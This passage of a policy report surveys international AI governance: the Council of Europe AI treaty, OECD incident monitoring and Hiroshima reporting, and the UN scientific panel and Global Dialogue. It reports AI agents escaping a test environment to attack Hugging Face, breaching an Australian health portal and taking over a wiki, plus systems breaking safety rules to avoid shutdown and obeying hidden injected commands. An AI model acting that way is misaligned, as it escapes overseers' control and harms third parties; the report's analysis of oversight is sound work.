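The third exemption is for research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, its design and development should in principle comply too. Waiting until then makes sense for a system that does harm only when it is used, but it suits frontier models less well, because much of their training and testing before release would be exempt. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have safety institutes step in at that stage. The Council of Europe treaty also does not define "made available for use". If a developer's own staff relied on a new model for months before customers could buy it, a government could argue either way about whether the treaty applied.

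### The choice on private companies

Article 3(1) requires members to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other private AI activities, Article 3(1)(b) requires members to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.

They can do this by applying the main obligations (Chapters II to VI) to companies, or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change the declaration at any time. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database held declarations from only three of the 21 signatories.

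| | Date of declaration | Commitment on private companies | Law or measure named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Applies Chapters II to VI | None |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | Takes other appropriate measures | None |
| EU | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Applies Chapters II to VI to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU | The AI Act, with other EU law where relevant |

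Suppose private employers in all three places use the same AI system to reject job applicants. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to such employers, so a rejected applicant should get protections like those of the housing claimant. But the treaty binds Norway, not the employer, so Norway needs domestic measures to make the promise effective.

An applicant in the EU would rely on the AI Act, which binds companies directly. Ukraine could encourage employers to follow a voluntary code, and an applicant there might then have no new right to complain. Ukraine would still have to report to the Conference on what it had done, and its other human rights obligations would still apply. Its declaration also leaves it free to pass a strict law later.

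The two options may differ less than they appear to. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) finds them hard to tell apart because governments have wide discretion over the measures they use. A declaration is therefore better evidence of what a government intends than of what a company will have to do. The EU's declaration is the most informative of the three because it names a law that people can read.

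The EU's decision to sign the treaty, which Stoyanova quotes, provides for the EU to implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The proposed decision to ratify, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), uses the same word. Under Article 27 of the treaty, EU countries apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as this does not undermine the treaty's purpose.

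The treaty may in turn give the AI Act some protection. Once the treaty is in force, an EU decision to weaken the Act's rules for companies could raise a question of international law as well as EU politics. The protection is slight because the EU could amend its declaration and choose "other appropriate measures" instead.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The EU and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, signed the treaty on the first day. By September 2025, 16 countries and the EU had signed (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in December 2025, followed in 2026 by Armenia in January, North Macedonia in May and Albania in June.

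The October 2026 record lists only one ratification, by the EU. The European Parliament's *Parliament backs EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour on 11 March, with 74 abstentions. The EU completed ratification in May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force. Three of the required ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states, and the EU does not count towards these because it is not a member state. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 European signatories outside the EU, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. If the fifth ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Nobody had ratified it by November 2025, when some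 websites say it took effect.

Switzerland's plans help to explain the delay. Its government intends to ratify and is preparing a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the Swiss communications office, OFCOM, public consultation on the draft is not due until spring 2027. A government that changes its law before ratifying will take longer than one that relies on existing law, so slow ratification does not necessarily show indifference.

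### What the negotiators took out

Earlier drafts were stricter. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that those of June 2022 and early 2023 covered both public and private bodies. They also gave people specific rights, including the rights to access records about an AI system's use, to have a human review, and to know that they were dealing with a machine.

The July 2023 draft removed the direct rules for companies and most of these rights. It kept the right to know and included the option of dealing with a person where appropriate. The final text omits that option and requires governments only to "seek to ensure" that people receive notice, as appropriate for the context.

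Civil society groups blamed the involvement of countries such as the United States for weaker safeguards and for their own exclusion from the drafting. The explanatory report records 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers, but the drafting group met in private. Stoyanova cautions that because governments' positions remain unpublished, it is hard to establish who obtained which change. The drafts do show that the protections weakened during the negotiations.

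The treaty also contains little on severe risks from frontier models, and does not mention such models, training compute or catastrophic harm. Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover frontier models, and a government could treat a model that helps people make biological weapons as a threat to the right to life and manage the risk under Article 16. But members do not have to agree on a dangerous level of capability or use the same tests, and they must exchange information about significant risks only "as appropriate". A government that relied on voluntary measures for companies could probably comply without examining a frontier model before its release.

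### The defence of a general treaty

The 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to bind themselves to general duties. There is some support for the last reason, since the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom and much of non-EU Europe signed.

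Stoyanova also argues that general duties need not be weak. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories, whereas the treaty covers any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments have to match their measures to the severity and likelihood of the harm. A new kind of system would fall under these duties without anyone having to add it to a list.

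This is a good argument about scope, but a general duty still lets a reluctant government do little. The feasibility study predicted that states would accept being bound, but signatures are weak evidence of that. Two years after the treaty opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, and the EU already had a detailed AI law. Nobody can know whether the United States would have refused to sign the 2022 draft. If it never ratifies, the other members will have accepted looser wording partly for the sake of a country the treaty does not bind.

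### How high the floor is

The treaty sets a legal minimum. Article 22 allows members to give people more protection than the treaty requires, and Article 21 bars interpreting the treaty as reducing rights that people already have. Members cannot opt out of individual articles, with one exception for federal states such as the United States and Switzerland. Where their regions have authority over a subject, the central government may only have to inform the regional authorities of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act.

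The treaty's minimum standards are strictest for public authorities, which in every member country would have to document their use of AI, allow complaints about it and accept independent oversight. Each government largely sets its own standards for companies. The treaty would do little to prevent a dangerous frontier model, so a governance system that used it as a baseline would need a protocol or a separate agreement to do that.

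Courts could raise the treaty's minimum standards without an amendment. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, whom Stoyanova cites, expects it to use this one in the same way. The treaty's vague principles on transparency or autonomy could then influence judgments against countries such as Norway or the United Kingdom. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, so protection might become stronger in Europe than elsewhere.

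The treaty is open for signature only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the 11 outside countries that helped to negotiate it. Other countries, including China, India, Brazil and every African state, will have to wait until it enters into force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the treaty's existing parties.

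## Observatories and incident monitoring

The Council of Europe's treaty asks members to exchange information about significant risks only where appropriate, so a government could join it and still learn little about what AI systems do in other countries. An observatory would collect and publish this information. Its value depends on its data sources and on whether anyone is required to supply the data.

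### Two proposals from July 2023

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes a body with six tasks. Its incident database would record what each system was for, how people used it, and how the developer trained and tested it. A registry would cover the systems with the largest effects, judged by the number of people affected, the hours people spend using them and how much is at stake. An annual report would include forecasts for technologies likely to arrive within two or three years. The observatory would also gather figures on AI spending and use, run working groups on subjects such as jobs and health care, and draft model laws for governments to adapt.

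An AI observatory would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but would have to work much faster. It would also concentrate on facts and leave governments to decide what to do. Mulgan and colleagues give legitimacy as the reason. The observatory would need the support of the United States, China, the EU, the UK and India, which want different rules but might still accept the same figures. In 2023, for example, China proposed to ban language models with content that "subverts state power", while the United States was likely to want as much freedom as possible.

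The separation is incomplete, because the observatory would ideally also set rules on access to models so that outsiders could examine them. The proposal does not explain how the observatory would make companies comply. It does suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does, to uncover information that companies keep secret. But US schemes usually pay informants a share of the penalties that an enforcement agency collects, and an observatory would not collect penalties.

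Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), which the council developed with the engineering association IEEE, puts enforcement in a different body. Its framework has five parts:

1. a neutral technical organization to identify the most widely accepted laws, practices and standards;
2. a global AI observatory;
3. a body with limited enforcement powers, perhaps within the UN;
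4. a set of methods for certifying that systems meet standards, which developers could not apply to their own products;
5. free technical tools for auditing and transparency.

The observatory would keep four registries. The first would list harmful incidents. The second would list new and expected applications, so that regulators could act before a system came into use. The third would cover each system's tests, updates and track record in the countries that had used it, mainly to help governments that cannot afford their own evaluations. The fourth would trace where data, code and models came from.

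There is also a legal reason for the separation. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue that only the enforcement body needs a treaty. An observatory would benefit from one, or at least from a resolution, but could start under soft law. This is a considerable advantage because states ratify treaties slowly. However, an observatory without a treaty has no legal right to anyone's records.

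### The OECD's policy database and incident monitor

The nearest existing equivalent is the OECD's AI policy observatory. The Carnegie Council criticized it and other existing observatories for not representing all countries, providing no oversight and lacking depth. The OECD has since begun work on a policy toolkit with countries outside its AI partnership, and on live data about computing capacity and investment.

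The observatory's policy database collects national AI policies and initiatives, so an official drafting a strategy can look up what other countries have tried. Collecting policies is the easiest part of the observatory's work because governments usually publish them, but a list of policies cannot show whether they work.

Incidents are harder to find because nobody has to announce them. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be damage to health, property, communities or the environment, a violation of rights, or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

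According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with a news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event is labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm.

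Another model writes a summary from three articles by different news outlets and fills in details such as the type of harm and who suffered it. Software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and the model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 18,935 by 10 November, an increase of roughly 23 a day. The methodology page gives the daily average as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD is also relabelling its records from before November 2024, so some of the growth may come from old events.

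The total is a poor measure of how much harm AI is doing, because it mixes very different events. In November 2026 the monitor's incidents included a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs, which the software classified as a violation of labour rights. In another, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. The hazards included a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Some of these labels are defensible, because the OECD's definition covers both labour rights and property.

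### Counting news instead of harm

The OECD acknowledges that the news probably covers only some incidents. Reporters may never hear of a faulty benefits system in a small town, and a problem that was news in 2023 may no longer interest them. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a falling share, and others intermittent bursts. A falling share could mean that a harm has become rarer, that it has become familiar, or that other AI stories have grown faster. Incidents overall have declined as a share of AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

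The four-day window causes a different error by splitting one event into several entries. The software adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. From 11 to 13 July 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) is dated 25 July. More entries followed on 28 July, 31 July and 6 August, and an entry of 6 September about another OpenAI incident included the attack again. The later entries added facts, such as a breach of a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs, but a researcher who counted entries would count this attack five times.

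Human editors avoid some of these mistakes but work more slowly. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, about as many as the OECD's monitor adds in five days. Many were older events that its editor found by searching non-English news outlets. Its next roundup contained a cluster of cases from Kosovo because the editor looked closely at local coverage of manipulated media around an election, then worked back through earlier coverage. The project warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country.

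Better sources would improve incident monitoring more than better software would. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) sets out a reporting format with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. If a transport regulator in one country and a health regulator in another both used it, researchers could compare their cases. The OECD is developing a process that will let anyone submit incidents in this format, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor. These rulings and decisions would be valuable because courts and regulators can demand evidence that journalists cannot.

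### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

The OECD also collects information from companies. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, from its Hiroshima Process, lists 11 actions, which the OECD turned into a questionnaire in February 2025. The questionnaire covers seven themes: risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance and incident management, labelling of AI-generated content, research, and wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

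Nineteen organizations took part in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025, and the year's total reached 25 reports. A simpler version followed in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that build models and those that only use them, and with more attention to AI agents. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had promised to complete it. By 19 November, the OECD had listed 35 reports from 2026. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had promised, but neither had a 2026 report listed yet. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

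OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years, and the Paris transport operator RATP joined in 2026. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not report. Wider participation helps small companies that want to learn from others, but it does not make up for the missing frontier developers.

The questionnaire asks about practices and policies. A company might describe how it tests models before release, who can stop a launch and how staff should report an incident. The OECD's first study of the answers covered 20 organizations. According to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the press release for that study, many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

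That finding concerns what organizations that volunteered wrote about themselves. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials check that an organization comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they don't check whether the answers are true. Organizations must also leave out confidential information, which may include the results that outsiders most need.

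The OECD can ask a company for additional material, some of it non-public. If the company ignores a request, misses its yearly report or acts contrary to what it reported, the OECD can remove it from the list of participants. Removal is the only penalty. The OECD would probably learn of a false answer only from a journalist, a regulator or a whistleblower.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, an analysis of the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, notes that reporting has improved because several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. Readers can therefore count how many organizations report a practice and see how each one applies it. This is making the reports a better survey of company policy, though they remain weak evidence of what companies actually do.

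### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), it entered without permission a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agent got past the portal's security but did not reach individuals' medical records.

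*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. The table compares these events with what a monitor that relies on news could have recorded.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Available to a news monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | Nothing |
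| August | OpenAI discovers the breach | Nothing |
| September | OpenAI emails the Australian authorities | Nothing |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | The breach and the late notice |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologizes and publishes its account | The company's version |
| 10 November | The OECD's monitor lists Albanese's plan for an AI safety regulator | The government's response |

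Such a monitor could not detect the breach for 97 days. During that time, other governments had no warning to check their own systems for similar intrusions. The monitor's entry of 10 November is mainly about the new regulator, but the software labelled it an incident because the article also described the breach. Somebody studying incidents by date could therefore place the June breach in November. The AI Incident Database groups five reports about the breach under one record, number 1707.

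The Hiroshima reports would not have filled the gap, because the questionnaire is not a channel for urgent warnings. OpenAI described its practices in April 2025 and again in a report that the OECD published on 2 October 2026. OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better, and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify and disclose such events.

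Mulgan and colleagues' observatory would have wanted details that were not in the news, such as how OpenAI had trained and evaluated the model. Only OpenAI had that information, and the observatory would have had no power to demand it. Like the Australian government, it would have had to wait for OpenAI to email.

### Voluntary reports and legal duties

A company that reports voluntarily can leave out whatever would embarrass it. In spring 2026 OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and, according to the OECD incident monitor, posted more than 18,000 messages there. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The OECD monitor added its entry months after the takeover.

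OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company promised to share its own framework. The OECD already had a common format, but the format itself does not oblige companies to use it, so the complaint is partly fair.

Regional and national laws could supply the missing obligation to report incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to report some serious incidents, and Albanese's planned regulator would require rapid reports and impose penalties. Regulators could then compel the reports and an observatory could publish what they learned, which is close to the division of work that the Carnegie Council wanted. This is better than giving the observatory its own powers because it doesn't need a new treaty, but regulators would have to agree to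 share reports that companies will often want to keep confidential.

A legal duty also needs a threshold, and companies may not have to report events below it. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a post for a training company, that the wiki takeover fell below the EU's threshold. If so, an observatory that relied on compulsory reports would have missed one of the year's most informative cases. An observatory would still need voluntary reports and journalism to learn about near misses and harms too small or unusual to fit the legal definition.

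Even complete reporting would leave governments unsure how likely a future harm is. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post on the OECD's site, gives three reasons: there is little historical evidence, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests does not always predict how they will perform in use. It recommends reducing vulnerabilities and limiting the spread of harm without waiting for reliable probabilities. Incident records can support that approach even when they are too incomplete for statistics. For instance, a single well-documented case can show that a government needs a dedicated contact point for AI companies.

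A duty to report also cannot make a company notice an incident sooner. In the Australian case, it could have shortened the delay between August, when OpenAI discovered the breach, and September, when it told the government. It could not have helped in the weeks before the discovery, when OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done.

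## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Incident databases and company reports supply evidence about AI, but someone has to assess what it shows. In 2025 the UN gave this work to a scientific panel and set up an annual forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the panel's findings.

### Two of seven recommended parts

The plan came from the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a framework for AI training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect or enforce.

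In September 2024, UN members committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding agreement on digital policy. Talks on the details began in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The talks led to resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which members adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

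The resolution created none of the other five parts. Capacity, compatible rules and open data became topics for the Dialogue. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which already existed, does some of the work of the proposed AI office by coordinating the panel's staff. The fund is still only a proposal. The Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026) called for progress on it in May, and the panel described it as "proposed" in its July report.

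The two parts that survived need little money and impose no binding obligations. The panel has received no new money from the UN's regular budget and has relied on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Governments also agreed to exclude military AI, which negotiators made explicit in the draft of June 2025, so the panel does not assess autonomous weapons.

### How the panel works

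The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call, considers governments' nominations and recommends a list to the General Assembly, which appoints the members. The Assembly appointed the first group in February 2026. No more than two members can share a nationality or affiliation, and none can work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but this rule does not exclude people who work for AI companies. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

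The panel may publish one summary report a year, as well as thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe how well a kind of regulation works but cannot tell governments to adopt it. Such rules are usually meant to protect credibility. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that an assessment should avoid prescribing solutions so that it does not become entangled in global politics.

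The line is hard to keep to. The panel's first report recommends no particular law, but it makes two judgements about policy. It concludes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it objects to banning children from all generative AI because a ban would conflict with useful applications in education and health care.

Governments have less control over this panel than over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or its counterpart for biodiversity. In those bodies, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, whereas the AI panel approves its own text. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how this came about. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel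 and a larger one in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution is vague and does not establish who writes the panel's rules of procedure.

This independence makes the panel much faster than the IPCC, which takes six or seven years to complete each assessment. But it also means no government has had to accept the panel's conclusions. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the science afterwards.

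### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The members reviewed existing research and did no testing of their own. They broadly agree with the report, but none of them has to endorse every point. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere.

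The central warning in the summary on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The full United Nations report gives several reasons. Developers design most of the tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers, by contrast, face standardized assessment by independent bodies.

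The panel considers AI agents a bigger change for governance than earlier AI systems, because agents act for their users with little supervision. Nobody can guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some AI systems have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also hijack agents by hiding commands in documentation or code, and widely used coding agents ran such commands in up to 84% of attempts. AI also helps defenders. Advanced models helped the makers of Firefox fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

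The evidence of benefits is strongest for systems that do one well-defined task. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because an existing care network gave patients follow-up treatment.

In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, the effect of AI depended heavily on the system's design. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. But the students who relied on the ordinary chatbot learned less from the practice work, even though they completed more of it, and they underperformed in a later assessment.

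AI is also less useful where it handles the local language badly. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The panel is more cautious about jobs. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome. That is plausible, but the US figure covers only young workers, which may explain some of the difference.

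The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company codes. They are fragmented and mostly corporate, and few come with any measure of whether they work. The panel lists their effectiveness among the main gaps in the evidence, along with AI's effect on productivity and the risk that it could help somebody create a pandemic. Scientists therefore cannot yet tell governments designing a layered system which instruments reduce harm.

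### Briefs between the annual reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can respond to events through its thematic briefs. It published the first on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the attack combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

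The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. It concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy.

Ten weeks is fast for an international scientific body, though slow for a warning. That speed has drawbacks. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, and the panel released this one unedited. A second brief followed in November. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries do not need to develop frontier models to benefit from AI, and that specialized systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

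### Two days in Geneva

The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* records delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. The resolution limits the Dialogue to two days a year and gives it no power to adopt rules.

Its main product was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, which came out on 8 September. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

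1. AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
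4. Governing AI requires cooperation among governments, companies and other groups, and the UN's universal membership makes it a suitable place to bring them together.

Few governments would reject any of these points, which include no deadlines, sums of money or tests that a model must pass. The co-chairs wrote the summary, so it gives their reading of the discussion and is not binding.

Some participants wanted more than the four areas of convergence. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as the priorities, according to IISD, which reports on UN meetings. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, a record of discussions among civil society and other groups in Geneva, contains similar calls for agreed red lines and for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable, neither of which is in the four areas.

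The first session also adopted none of the six documents that Camelli and de Mooij had proposed, such as a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They had planned to spread that work over the first two Dialogues, so it is too early to count this as a failure.

### Who mentioned human rights

The statements that governments made in Geneva make the agreement on human rights look weaker. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI capacity had none either. But the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Ayalew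 and colleagues conclude that countries disagree about the need for a global approach based on human rights.

These statements are better evidence of different priorities than of outright opposition. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and Uruguay itself belongs to the Group of 77. A bloc's statement contains only what all its members can accept, so it may omit things that many of them support. But governments that leave human rights out of their opening statements will probably not make them a priority in negotiations.

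Ayalew and colleagues see more hope of firm commitments on access to AI technology and on the ability to govern it. This fits the UN's work on development and was a recurring theme in the statements.

### Two scientific assessments

An international assessment of AI research, now called the International AI Safety Report, predates the UN's panel. The UK government commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. An interim edition appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, according to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a page from the UK's technology department, DSIT. PR Newswire's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026) announced the second in February 2026.

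| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | More than 100 experts under one chair |
| Role of governments | Can nominate members but do not approve the text | Nominate many of the advisers |
| Time to first publication | Four months from the panel's first meeting | Six months from the Bletchley summit |
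| Between annual editions | Thematic briefs | A "Key Update" in October 2025 |

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues also recommended two assessments, but with a clearer division of work. The UN assessment would cover a broad range of subjects over several years, with governments closely involved because taking part would make them more likely to accept the results. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

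The UN chose something close to the design they warned against, so two groups of independent scientists now publish annual reports on overlapping subjects. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report for several important claims, including the evidence dilemma that governments face. A government that reads the same warning in both reports should not treat it as two independent confirmations.

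Still, the UN panel adds a good deal because it covers farming, schools and neglected languages, which matter more to many countries than the behaviour of frontier models. It also has a mandate from the whole UN membership, whereas only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones, were involved in the early work on the Safety Report. The Safety Report has more than twice as many experts as the panel and a narrower subject, so it can examine technical questions in more depth. Both are worth having if the panel continues to rely on the Safety Report for much of the detail on frontier AI and spends its own time on other subjects. If each reviews the same papers every year, they will mostly duplicate work and compete for the same experts.

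### Legitimacy and weak agreement

The UN's strongest claim to host these discussions is that every country belongs to it. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), also by de Mooij, argues that bringing all countries together on formally equal terms gives the UN's work a political legitimacy that the G7, the OECD and the AI summits lack. But de Mooij acknowledges that this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. The co-chairs noted in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what a treaty would have to settle.

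Supporters reply that the Dialogue can be useful without producing rules. Ayalew and colleagues describe it as a place where governments can compare the approaches of different forums and, where appropriate, make them compatible. According to an event report published by the Global Network Initiative, Tammsaar called the creation of a UN platform the Dialogue's core achievement. A country outside the OECD could, for example, learn about the OECD's incident reporting format there and adopt it. Child protection was also a prominent theme in Geneva, and de Mooij thinks discussion of it could lead to cooperation.

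The reply is convincing for child protection and access to AI, because governments broadly want the same things and can make progress without all agreeing on the details. It is much less convincing for frontier safety, where the support of a hundred countries cannot replace the consent of the few whose companies build the most capable models. A small group that included those few might agree on limits sooner, but other countries would then have to live with rules they did not help write.

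### What the 2027 session has to produce

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The panel's next annual report is due in time for it. The co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance.

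Such a text would carry more weight than a co-chairs' summary, because governments would have to negotiate its content. It would still be soft law at most. Williams and Cha have little time, since they took up the role in mid-October 2026, less than seven months before the session.

The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation dates that review to September 2027 in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The General Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The panel's members will then be about halfway through their three-year appointments and will probably have published only one full annual report.

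## The international network of AI safety institutes

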